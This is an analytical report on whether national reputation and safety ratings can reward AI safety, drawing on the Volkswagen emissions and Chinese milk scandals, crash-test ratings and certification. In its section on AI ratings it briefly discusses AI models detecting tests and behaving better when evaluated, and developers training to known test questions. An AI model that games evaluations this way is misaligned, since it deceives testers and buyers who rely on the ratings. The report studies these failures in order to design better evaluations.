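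Whether a shared name strengthens companies' incentives also depends on what buyers can learn from a product's success or failure. Where success takes rare expertise, one good product is strong evidence of competence, and a shared name helps if buyers already think well of the group. Neeman and colleagues expect national labels to work for this reason in Swiss watches, German cars and US software. Where even bad companies usually produce something acceptable, and only bad companies fail, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. A shared name then helps if buyers start with a low opinion of the group, because one failure does not lead them to reject every company in it. If they start with a high opinion, separate names give stronger incentives.

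AI's capabilities resemble the first case, since a company without expertise cannot build a model that does difficult work. Preventing rare disasters is closer to the second, because buyers learn far more from a disaster than from a year without one. The favorable result for US software therefore does not apply to this kind of safety. A country that buyers already trust to prevent disasters would do better if buyers judged each of its developers separately.

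### Which AI companies would gain

Few countries have more than one or two frontier developers, and even the United States has only a handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Having so few companies limits free riding, but may not limit it enough to make investing in safety worthwhile. The limit was five companies in the earlier example because the upgrade was worth five times its cost. If buyers value a safety measure at only one and a half times its cost, even two equal companies are too many. Frontier developers also share their country's reputation with many more companies that sell applications built on their models, and free riding among those companies is likely to be severe.

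Frontier developers are well known in their own right. If a share *ρ* of buyers judge a company by its own record and the rest go by the national average, the company in the free-riding example recovers 10*ρ* + 10(1 − *ρ*)/*n* for each upgraded unit. With ten companies, the upgrade pays as soon as more than one buyer in nine knows the company, so a little recognition does a lot to prevent free riding. Recognition also reduces the influence of the national reputation, which affects only a tenth of buyers if the other 90% know the company.

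Buyers can recognize a name, however, without knowing how safe the product is. Cagé and Rouzet assume that buyers eventually learn a company's true quality. That is reasonable for everyday reliability, but buyers of a credence good may never learn it, and the country of origin could go on influencing them for years. Such a reputation would do little to make companies safer. Buyers who cannot see one company's quality cannot see the national average either, so a company that upgraded would not earn even its 1/*n* share.

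Some risks come from the country itself, as with the US order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, and they affect even famous developers. Otherwise, a good national reputation usually helps newcomers most. When it rises from 80 to 110 in the earlier example, a new exporter of quality 120 earns 30 more on its first sale, while an exporter that buyers already know earns nothing extra. A leading American developer would gain little abroad from being American, but a small Korean company offering X-ray-reading software to Brazilian hospitals could gain a great deal, because the hospitals have probably never heard of it. The developers that most shape a country's reputation therefore benefit least from it, and the companies that need it most are too small to uphold it. Because a careless newcomer would earn the same extra 30 as a careful one, a government that builds its country's reputation has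 good reason to set a standard for the companies that benefit from it.

Buyers also need to know where a product comes from. McQuade and colleagues assume that exporters cannot misrepresent their origin, and note that European customs officers have destroyed thousands of bottles falsely labeled as Champagne. The origin of an AI system is harder to determine. If the Korean company builds its software on a Chinese model and runs it in an American data center, a hospital could reasonably judge it by any of the three countries' reputations. Cagé and Rouzet expect manufacturers to move production to obtain a favorable "made in" label, but a software company might only need to open an office.

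## What scandals did to other exporters from the same country

If buyers judge a company partly by its country, a scandal at one company should reduce sales at others from the same country, even those that did nothing wrong. Economists have measured such losses after the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's diesel cars and the 2008 scandal over contaminated Chinese milk.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

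On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the Volkswagen group of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them look cleaner in official tests than they were on the road. Volkswagen admitted it two days later. The university researchers who first noticed the problem had also tested a BMW, which passed. But German carmakers had long used "German engineering" to sell their cars, and a 2014 Volkswagen commercial told Americans that "the best cars in the world come from Germany".

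In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that the Volkswagen emissions scandal lowered the value American buyers placed on other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057, and that this reduced those makers' annual US sales by 34.6%. Their 2019 working paper, revised in 2021, has the same estimates and describes the method in full.

The study first compares US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart with those of non-German makes, leaving out the Volkswagen group's Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. Sales in the two groups had grown at similar rates before the scandal. In the year after it, growth at the three German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. The relative drop was 8.4 points for non-diesel cars alone, so Americans were not just giving up on diesel.

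This comparison cannot isolate the harm to reputation, because many drivers who gave up on Volkswagen would have picked another German car. The other German makers therefore gained some customers from the scandal while losing others. To separate the two effects, Bachmann and colleagues modeled how households choose cars. They used surveys in which buyers named the car they had bought and the other car they had considered most seriously. These answers indicate which cars Volkswagen's customers would switch to. They then simulated the 2014 market as if the scandal had already happened, with prices unchanged.

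| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Cars per year | Change from 2014 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lower opinion of German cars | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Customers arriving from Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Changed taste for diesel | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% |

The 34.6% is thus the damage to reputation alone. The net loss was 23.5%, worth $7.7 billion a year.

An earlier draft estimated a smaller net loss of about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion, which one of the researchers explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned ‘Made in Germany’ Into a Liability*. The draft put the damage to reputation at $26.5 billion and the loss from falling interest in diesel at $0.7 billion, but sales to customers leaving Volkswagen offset $22 billion of this. In the revised version, the damage to reputation is $11.2 billion and the offset is only $3.4 billion.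 The draft's $26.5 billion is hard to believe, since the three makes' entire US revenue in 2014 was about $33 billion. The net loss differs much less between the two versions than its parts do.

Even the revised figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in buyers' valuation runs from about zero to about $4,200. The estimate also depends on only three makes and one year of sales after the scandal, so anything else that reduced American demand for German luxury cars in 2016 would be counted as an effect of the scandal. The simulated net loss of 23.5% is more than twice the 9.2 points in the simple comparison.

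Other evidence does suggest that opinions changed. In the two weeks after the news broke, the share of Twitter posts that were positive about the other German makes fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to non-German makes, from about 12% in August. The share of negative posts hardly changed, whereas for Volkswagen it rose by about 29 points. Google searches for Volkswagen rose sharply, but searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed within their normal range. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that Americans thought less of German cars but did not suspect BMW of cheating. People can be suspicious without searching, but suspecting BMW only because it is German would also show that the companies share a reputation.

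The Volkswagen case offers some hope that buyers will punish companies for harming others. The extra pollution mostly hurt people other than the drivers, and Volkswagen still lost customers, although they may have cared more about the lie or their cars' resale value. But buyers could not have detected the cheating by driving the cars. Volkswagen had been selling them since 2009 before outside testing exposed the cheating.

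### Contaminated milk

In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers were found to have diluted their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk seem richer in protein in tests. About 300,000 infants fell ill and six died, according to *How can trade partners be chosen when facing food scandals?* (Yan, Cai and Guo, 2023). Inspectors found melamine in milk powder from 22 well-known companies.

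Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined data on each company's exports with the government's inspection reports. This let them separate companies that had sold contaminated products from those that had passed inspection and those that had never been inspected. They found "sizable" losses among uncontaminated companies. The best-known figures come from their 2019 working paper, in which export revenue at contaminated companies fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on uncontaminated companies was 64% as large, so their export revenue fell by more than half relative to the same trend. The abstract of the published article repeats neither number, so both are best treated as provisional.

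Yan and colleagues compared China's trade in milk and cream with its trade in butter, which had less to do with the scandal, and estimated that milk exports fell by 65.8%. Butter is made from milk too, so if buyers also became wary of Chinese butter, the true loss was larger. Some of the loss came from bans that many governments placed on Chinese dairy products, which shut out careful exporters along with careless ones.

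New exporters, which had no record of their own, suffered more than established ones in the Bai study.

### Why a clean inspection did not help

Companies that government inspectors cleared did no better than companies they never inspected, so a government may not be able to protect its honest exporters by naming the dishonest ones.

Foreign buyers may not have believed the inspectors. Sanlu, the company at the center of the scandal, had known about the contamination since December 2007, but the public did not hear of it until September 2008. Buyers may also never have learned which companies had passed, because foreign news reports, unlike Chinese ones, usually did not list the contaminated companies. Bai and colleagues found smaller losses in countries where people knew more about which companies were involved, which suggests that a lack of information caused at least part of the losses.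 This explanation is more hopeful because a government can publicize inspection results more easily than it can make people trust them.

Many dairy companies also bought milk from scattered suppliers, so a clean test of one month's milk powder was weak evidence that the next month's was safe. AI applications that run on another company's model have a similar weakness, because test results for the application may no longer hold once the model changes.

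But few exporters had been inspected and cleared, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Companies could also seek private certificates to set themselves apart, but a certificate does less to distinguish a company as more companies obtain one.

### How long the damage lasted

Chinese milk exports did not return to their earlier level until the end of 2014, according to Yan and colleagues. They also cite a 2011 Chinese television report that 70% of consumers were still afraid to buy domestic milk.

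*Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock*, a 2023 draft paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues, estimates that China's dairy imports rose by 156% relative to its other imports between 2008 and 2020, even though imported products cost at least 40% more than domestic ones and inspectors found no more melamine in Chinese milk after 2008. Rising incomes could explain some of this growth, but two patterns suggest that the scandal contributed. Imports grew faster in cities closer to the companies whose milk was contaminated, and people living near those companies lost more confidence in food safety, though not in traffic or medical safety.

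Volkswagen recovered much faster and had regained market share in the United States by 2017. Sun and colleagues think scandals do less lasting damage in rich countries because people there trust regulators to fix the problem. That is plausible, but the two scandals also differed in other ways. Most obviously, the milk killed children. If the explanation is right, companies in a country with a trusted regulator have less to fear from being caught, because they can expect buyers to forgive them sooner.

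### Losing a good name and gaining one

Both scandals show what exporters lose when their country's reputation is damaged. The argument for a national reputation in AI depends on countries also gaining from a better reputation, which neither scandal shows.

The nearest evidence is Zhong (2018), in *Reputation of Quality in International Trade*, which matched US product recalls with imports from each country between 1990 and 2009. In Zhong's model, a country's reputation is the share of its products that buyers believe to be safe. They revise it after each period according to the recalls they see:

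new reputation = (*N* × old reputation + *S* × latest safe share) / (*N* + *S*)

Here *N* is the number of units the country has sold so far, *S* is the number it sold in the latest period, and the latest safe share is the fraction of those *S* units that were safe, as estimated from recalls. If there were no recalls, that share is 1.

If a country has sold 9 million toys, sells another million each year and has a reputation of 90%, a year without recalls raises its reputation to 91%. A year in which recalls suggest that only half of its toys were safe lowers it to 86%, and the country then needs four years without recalls to get back to 90%. Although buyers in this model give bad news no special weight, a good reputation falls faster than it rises because they already expect nearly every toy to be safe. A perfect year is only slightly better than they expected, while a bad year can be much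 worse.

Zhong calculates that an average large exporter would need almost 36 years without a recall to improve its reputation by 10%. A 10% better reputation raises market share by 14.9% on average. Reputation matters most for toys and children's clothes and hardly at all for some other products, such as lamps. But the data contain few sudden improvements in reputation, so the 14.9% depends on the model's assumption that buyers respond as strongly to an improvement as to an equal decline.

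AI exporters have much shorter records than toy exporters, so their countries' reputations could change faster. If the country in the example had sold only 1 million toys, one clean year would raise its reputation from 90% to 95%, and the same bad year would lower it from 90% to 70%.

Some producers gained from the two scandals. In Bachmann and colleagues' model, sales of Japanese, Korean and American cars rose by 0.6% to 0.7% as confidence in Volkswagen fell. Dairy producers in Europe and Oceania gained more, because Chinese parents were willing to pay extra for imported milk. Parents paid this safety premium because they already trusted these producers more than Chinese companies, and the producers did not have to raise their standards to get it.

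### Whether exporters will police one another

The other German carmakers would have had good reason to pay for tests of Volkswagen's cars if they had known how much a scandal would cost them. But their incentive depends on their net loss, and sales to customers who left Volkswagen offset part of the damage, more than 80% of it in the earlier draft's figures. A company that sells the closest substitute for a disgraced product could even gain overall, and it would then have no commercial reason to prevent the scandal.

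Companies that want to protect a shared name can share information about one another and punish those that misbehave, according to *Sustaining Group Reputation*, which describes a laboratory experiment. Carmakers can buy a competitor's car and test it on the road. AI developers can likewise test each other's public models, but not unreleased ones like those that broke into Hugging Face.

A government can demand access to a company that its competitors can't get, and it cares about the losses of all its exporters. The experience of the cleared dairy companies suggests it should start inspecting before anything goes wrong, while buyers have no particular reason to doubt the results.

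## How ratings and certificates let buyers see safety

Passing a government inspection did not help China's uncontaminated dairy companies in 2008, but carmakers have gained sales by doing well in outside tests, and the tests have probably made cars safer. Drivers cannot judge how well a car would protect them in a serious crash, because most never have one. But a tester can crash a few cars on purpose and publish the results, so that buyers can compare how well the cars protect people.

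Testing also lowers the margin a seller needs to stay honest. In the earlier example, a seller whose unsafe product had a one in 100 chance of discovery per period needed a margin of 200. If an outside tester had an even chance of finding the fault each period, a margin of 4 would be enough.

A tester can publish how well each product did or only whether it passed. A certification mark is a label showing that a product or company meets a stated standard. It usually doesn't show by how much, so buyers cannot tell a product that barely passed from an excellent one, as they could with a graded rating.

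### How cars earn their stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) gives new cars up to five stars. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organizations and insurers support it, and it describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. In the United States, insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has graded cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor since 1995.

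In the first IIHS test, 40% of the car's front hit a barrier at 40 miles per hour. In 2012 IIHS added a harder version in which only 25% of the front hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that this impact often misses the frame's main rails, so the structure around the occupants has to absorb most of the energy. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. The grade depends on how far the wreckage pushes into the cabin, what injuries the dummy's sensors suggest, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Cars that do best across all the tests earn a "Top Safety Pick" award.

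Before 1997, European carmakers had to pass legal crash tests, but nobody published the results. Euro NCAP released its first ratings in February 1997, for seven small cars. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, four other cars earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one. Rover 100 sales collapsed and Rover withdrew the car within six months, while the models with two or three stars survived, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*.

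An industry struggles to argue that a safety test is too strict once one company passes it. When Euro NCAP began rating cars, carmakers said that no car could earn four stars and that cars would have to be built like "battering rams" to pass, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*, a history by one of the program's founding members. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so in that round. Carmakers objected again after Euro NCAP added a fifth star. When the Renault Laguna earned five stars in 2001, critics said the requirements were too severe for a small car, but Renault's small Modus met them in 2004. By then Renault was using its stars in advertisements, according to the European Commission.

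### Whether buyers follow the ratings

In August 2012 IIHS announced that the Volvo S60 had done well in its new test. For *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, Cicchino (2012) interviewed managers at 206 of the 314 US Volvo dealerships over the following weeks. Dealers who gave sales figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall. This is weak evidence because weekly sales vary for many reasons, the survey had no comparison group, and IIHS was measuring the success of its own test.

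*Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) compared sales of the Subaru Forester, which won an award, with sales of the Jeep Patriot, which received the lowest grade. Forester sales rose by 14% in a week while Patriot sales fell by 2%, so a general rise in car sales is unlikely to explain the Forester's gain. However, the poor grade seems to have reduced Patriot sales very little. The Rover 100 may be an exception, where a poor rating did more harm.

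The strongest evidence comes from *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025). Using new-car registrations in Texas, Duong and Scott estimate that a Top Safety Pick award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) raises demand for a model by about 11%. Some of that increase comes from makers and dealers advertising the award. IIHS changes its criteria most years, so the same test results can win an award in one year and not in another. Duong and Scott used these changes to compare cars with similar results, which helps separate the award's effect from other ways in which safer cars may be better. Makers publish their list prices before IIHS announces the awards, so the safety premium in this case is mostly extra sales rather than higher prices.

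The dealer surveys also suggest that a good result helps a company's other models. If only S60 sales had risen, the S60 would have had to make up about 44% of Volvo's sales for the total to rise by 18%. Neither survey examined whether other Japanese makers gained from the Forester's award. A crash rating identifies the model and its maker, so a buyer who has seen one has less reason to judge a car by its country. The maker keeps most of the reward for its safety work, which reduces free riding but also makes a national reputation less important.

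### How makers responded

IIHS had announced its program in advance, and carmakers started preparing before it published any results. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), an early version of a study by the economist Damien Sheehan-Connor, found that an unusually large number of models went through major redesigns in 1995, the year the tests began. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but designs after 1995 improved steadily.

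The study then tested whether those designs saved lives. It compared drivers' survival in head-on collisions that killed at least one driver, according to when each car had last been redesigned. Makers that hurried to redesign for the test may have differed from the rest, so the study used the year each model would normally have been due for a redesign. Like the test results, driver deaths showed no improvement in designs before 1995 and steady improvement afterwards. This trend implied a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, about a fifth of the total fall. The published version, *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022), put the benefit at at least $3,000 per vehicle, with 1,650 fewer deaths a year.

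Carmakers also responded to the harder test that IIHS added in 2012. About 10% of the first cars tested were rated good and 40% poor, but by 2023 virtually every car tested was rated good. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type and weight and the driver's age and sex. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, so nearly all the benefit came from reaching acceptable. These figures cover all frontal crashes, because crash records do not show which part of the front was hit, and the benefit is probably larger in the kind of crash that the test imitates.

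Cars come closer than any other product to the chain of events hoped for in AI, because buyers rewarded safety and rivals made their cars safer to keep up. But a good rating helps a carmaker less as rivals catch up, and it stops helping once every car has one. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 for this reason, and because federal law by then required similar strength. Testers have to keep introducing harder tests if they want carmakers to go on competing on safety.

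It is hard to establish how much of the improvement the ratings caused. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that 48,352 more people would have died between 1999 and 2024 if the share of cars rated good had stayed where it was when each test began. That is about 1,860 a year, close to Sheehan-Connor's figure. But all three work for IIHS, and their estimate does not adjust for drivers' age or the weight of their cars. The US road-safety agency's 2024 study credited the testing programs with saving almost no lives, because it had already counted the lives saved by airbags and other equipment that carmakers added in the same years. The two approaches answer different questions, since ratings may have led carmakers to add that equipment.

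Europe has less data. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that people in cars with more Euro NCAP stars suffer fewer severe injuries. But it says the program's net effect is difficult to quantify because hardly anyone has recorded the star ratings of cars on the road.

Voluntary ratings also leave some buyers with less safe cars. Only about half of the new cars sold in Europe in 2013 had five stars, according to *Europe's car safety framework needs 'overhaul'* (2016) by ETSC, a road-safety group that wanted stricter laws. A car that met only the legal minimum would have earned no stars. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, took 20 years to become compulsory. Defenders of ratings can fairly reply that the legal minimum alone would have left buyers with even less safe cars, and that ratings show lawmakers what carmakers can achieve. Ratings push carmakers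 that want safety-conscious customers to improve, but laws are needed to reach the rest.

### People outside the car

Euro NCAP has also tested how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. Carmakers responded quickly to the occupant ratings, and five stars became typical for new models within about ten years. But the European Commission called their response to the pedestrian tests over the same period "very poor". Fewer than 7% of cars earned three stars for pedestrian protection, and only one earned four. The Commission expected improvement only when new legislation took effect.

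The same organization tested the same makers' cars for both occupant and pedestrian protection, so the results probably differ because buyers pay for their own protection, while injured pedestrians have no part in the sale. Protecting pedestrians may also be harder to engineer, but makers had said the same about protecting occupants. Vulnerable road users have been one of Euro NCAP's four assessment categories since 2009, though several years later ETSC still found that cars did worse at protecting pedestrians than occupants.

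A heavy car protects its own occupants at the expense of people in lighter ones. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of a death in the other car by about 31% of the average risk. Crash ratings don't account for this because driving a car into a fixed barrier imitates a collision with a car of equal weight. A rating that included weight would give buyers a more accurate idea of their own risk, but it would also encourage them to buy heavier cars. Duong and Scott conclude that leaving weight out may be better for society.

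If AI buyers respond to ratings as car buyers did, the ratings would do more to improve the accuracy that hospitals and banks pay for than to prevent attacks on third parties.

### Pass marks and grades

Grades give buyers more information than a pass mark, but they do not always lead to safer products. Suppose buyers will pay 1 for each point of safety a test reveals, and three makers can add safety at different costs. Adding *s* points costs maker A *s*²/100, maker B *s*²/140 and maker C *s*²/180. If the tester publishes exact scores, each maker adds points until the next one would cost more than 1. If it publishes only pass or fail, no maker goes beyond the pass mark, and a maker that cannot reach the pass mark at a profit adds nothing.

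| What the tester publishes | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pass mark of 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pass mark of 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 53 |

At a pass mark of 90, maker A adds 40 points it would not otherwise have added, because it would get no reward if it fell short. But the tester has to know the makers' costs to choose that mark. If the mark is too low, the best maker cuts back, and if it is too high, most makers give up.

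Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, applied this reasoning to cars. Grades such as those from IIHS give buyers more information than a pass mark but less than an exact score, since a car at the bottom of "good" looks the same as one at the top. They simulated buyers choosing from the same range of cars using a continuous score instead. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year, because buyers chose different cars. Carmakers might then invest less in safety, but Liu and colleagues argue that the drop would have to be large to cancel the gain.

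Energy Star, a US government label for energy-efficient products, shows how buyers and makers respond to a pass mark. By law, American refrigerators also carry a yellow label with their estimated energy use and running cost, so buyers can go by either the certification or the energy figures. In April 2008 the government tightened the Energy Star requirement from 15% below the legal limit on electricity use to 20% below it. About half of the refrigerator models on the market (1,278 of 2,524) lost the label. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, could therefore observe the same refrigerator in the same store with and without the label.

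Houde estimated that 10% to 21% of buyers, depending on income, relied on the label. Another 34% to 56% responded to the actual cost of electricity, and the rest ignored energy use. Among buyers who relied on the label, those on low incomes would pay $163 for it and others more than $400, on top of the value of the electricity they expected to save. In 2008 the average labeled refrigerator used 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average unlabeled one, a saving of about $140 over 18 years at the prices of the time. Houde suggests that buyers may have paid extra for the label because they enjoyed doing something for the environment or mistook it for a sign of general quality.

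A safety mark could likewise raise a product's price by more than the added safety is worth. That would please a government that wants its exporters to charge more, but it would reward makers for getting the mark rather than for being safe. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that most refrigerator models just met either the legal limit or the Energy Star requirement, and few went further. Labeled models cost 1% to 6% more than they would have without the label. When the government announced a stricter requirement, makers brought out models that met it within the year, so they could probably have done better earlier. The requirements for a safety mark need regular tightening for the same reason that crash testers need new tests.

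### How certificates fail

The seller often chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year field experiment, they changed the market for some plants so that auditors had a reason to be accurate. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The drop in pollution matters more than the truthful reporting, because it shows that better certification can change how firms behave.

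Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets a legal or technical standard, can also fail because nobody checks. Until 2010, makers could certify products for Energy Star by sending in a list. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, set up four fake companies and submitted 20 invented products, according to its report *Energy Star Program* (2010). The program approved 15 of them, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010). Energy Star then required independent testing. Some manufacturers told the GAO that they might take part less because of the cost. A voluntary program has to stay affordable for sellers while being strict enough that buyers trust it.

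Lenient certificates attract dubious sellers, who may gain much more from them than honest sellers with good names do. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that websites with a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman judged trustworthiness using an automated service that checked sites for spyware and unwanted email, but Edelman was on that service's advisory board, and a seal for privacy policies does not promise that a site sends no spam. TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned down 12% of applicants and required every successful one to change something. Even so, buyers looking for a safe site would have done better to avoid the seal than to trust it.

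Makers may also design for the test instead of for safety. The 2012 crash test struck only the driver's side, so in 2017 IIHS added a passenger-side test to make sure that makers had improved both. In an extreme case, Volkswagen used software that turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

Labels can also multiply until buyers can no longer tell them apart, and a seller that fails one standard can look for an easier one. More than ten car-rating programs operate around the world, with different tests. They have agreed that carmakers may advertise only with the local program's logo, so a carmaker can't use stars it won under easier rules abroad. This matters more if the version it sells locally is less safe. Environmental labels have no such agreement. Even a second label from the same source can cause trouble. When Energy Star tried out a higher tier for the most efficient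 products, some companies complained that it would devalue the ordinary label.

A national mark also depends on continued government support, and companies will invest less in earning one if they doubt that it will last. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency told its staff that it would close Energy Star, according to Scientific American's *Shuttering of EPA’s Energy Star Program Would Affect Electric Bills*. The program survived, but the administration moved it to the Department of Energy in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026) reports.

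### What an AI safety rating would need

Crash tests work because they are repeatable, their scores predict real injuries, the testers are independent, and they can retest a product when it changes. An AI rating would need all four, but each is harder to achieve for AI.

A crash tester can use the same barrier, speed and dummy for every car, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to ask many times and report how often the model fails. This is manageable, and the US government's jailbreak test of DeepSeek produced a failure rate of this kind. Publishing the test is a bigger problem. Carmakers know exactly what the crash test involves, but a car built to survive it will usually survive similar crashes. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to handle them without addressing other dangers. Testers can keep the questions secret,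 but then developers and buyers have to take the score on trust.

IIHS can show that cars with good grades have fewer deaths by matching its grades with police reports and a federal record of every fatal crash on American public roads. AI has no comparable record, since the AI Incident Database relies on news reports. If developers and their customers had to report failures, researchers could learn whether highly rated systems leak less data or give bad medical advice less often. They could not do this for catastrophes, because there would be too few to compare, or none. A rating for catastrophic risk would have to rest on expert judgment about which test results are alarming, and nobody could check it against outcomes as IIHS checked its crash grades. It might still be useful, since even the rough accuracy label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment improved people's choices.

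A rater's independence depends on who funds it and how it gets access to what it rates. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and they lose money when people are hurt, so they have good reason to want accurate grades. Access is the harder part for AI, because testing an unreleased model or inspecting a developer's security requires the developer's permission, which lets the developer bargain over the terms.

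Foreign buyers may distrust a national tester that approves its own country's exporters, as they may have distrusted China's milk inspectors. Euro NCAP avoids this problem because several countries support it and it rates every maker's cars by the same rules. An AI rating run this way would be more believable, but less of the safety premium would depend on the developer's nationality, which is a drawback for a country that wants to profit from its reputation.

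Cars also change slowly, so IIHS can apply one test result to every vehicle with the same structure. AI models change much faster. A developer may update one without renaming it, and customers connect it to new data and tools. A rating that applied only to the tested version would soon be out of date. The alternative is to certify how the company works, as the environmental management standard ISO 14001 does. But a certificate for procedures can end up like TRUSTe's seal, which sites could earn with a suitable privacy policy.

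An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Testers can make their tests look more like real work and compare the results with records of actual use, but a more capable model may be better at recognizing a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars detect emissions tests, and investigators could later show that they had done so. An AI model could learn to detect safety tests without anyone intending it, so a careful developer and an honest tester could unknowingly publish a false rating.

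## How strict standards spread through trade

Ratings change products only if buyers pay attention to them. A law can change products even if buyers do not, and sometimes it also changes products in countries that never passed it. The political scientist David Vogel described how this happens in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Trading up is the spread of strict standards through trade, because exporters adapt to strict markets and then favor strict rules at home. Vogel called it the California effect, after the state whose limits on car exhaust other American states later matched. It works in four steps:

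1. A large, rich market sets a strict standard for a product and shuts out products that fail it.
2. Foreign companies that want to go on selling there redesign their products.
3. These companies would now rather make one version for all their customers than two.
4. In their home market, competitors undercut them with cheaper products that would fail the strict standard. They therefore ask their own government to adopt it, since they can already meet it and their competitors cannot.

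*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains why carmakers need their government's help to sell only clean cars at home. Cleaner cars cost more to make, so a company that switched voluntarily could lose customers to rivals selling cheaper, dirtier cars. Advanced engines also need cleaner fuel, which refineries mostly supply only when a government requires it.

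In 1970 the United States passed a law to cut exhaust emissions from new cars by 90%. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, describes how other car-making countries responded. Japan soon tightened its own rules and had them in force by 1978, before the Americans did. In Europe, Germany and the United Kingdom, both large car exporters, proposed adopting the American standards, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal. Germany pressed for stricter European rules again in the 1980s, partly because of public alarm about acid rain. By then its carmakers were already building cleaner cars for American customers, so a stricter rule would give them an advantage over some of their European competitors.

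### When a strict rule spreads

The law professor Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies choose to follow the rules elsewhere, and de jure when other countries copy them into law. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for one country or bloc to set rules for the world:

1. Market size: exporters would lose too much by leaving.
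2. Regulatory capacity: its regulators have the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. Strict rules: its standard is the strictest, so a product that meets it is usually acceptable elsewhere too.
4. Inelastic targets: the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Non-divisibility: companies cannot make different versions for different markets, or do not find it worthwhile.

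The first four conditions give a country control over what foreign companies sell to its own people. The country's rules change products elsewhere only if the fifth condition also holds. All five can hold for some companies and not for others. Korean and Japanese carmakers adapted to an EU directive on recycling cars and limiting the toxic metals in them, but it had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe. Even where companies adapt, other governments often leave their own laws unchanged. Bradford finds that much of global business follows EU rules on privacy, competition and food safety, although the United States has kept its own rules.

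The fourth condition explains why strict rules sometimes have the opposite result. The Delaware effect is the spread of lax rules, as governments loosen theirs to attract or keep business. It is named after Delaware, the US state where many American companies register because they like its corporate law. A company can register there without moving its factories or losing customers, so states with stricter corporate law lose registrations. Bradford gives a similar example from finance. In 2002 the United States adopted strict rules on corporate responsibility, and experts still disagree about whether these raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges.

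AI regulation can target either sales or training. A developer cannot move Europe's hospitals and banks, so it has to accept Europe's rules or give up those customers, but it can choose where to train its models. A country that regulates every model on sale there could therefore spread its standards, while one that regulates only the models its own companies train could drive the training abroad.

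Trading up depends on access to customers and doesn't require admiration for the country that makes the rules. Bradford writes that foreign companies would often prefer a different rule but adapt because of "involuntary incentives". She considers the EU's influence largely a by-product of building its own internal market. The argument for a national reputation is different because it relies on a country's own companies winning customers abroad. A large market could spread AI safety standards even if it had no successful developers, while a small country with excellent developers could earn a safety premium without being able to make foreign companies change anything.

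### Evidence from car emission rules

Saikawa found that the number of countries with comprehensive limits on car exhaust, strict enough to require catalytic converters, rose from two in 1976 to 46 by 2000 and 67 by 2009, including 36 developing countries. No treaty required these limits, although EU members had to follow EU rules.

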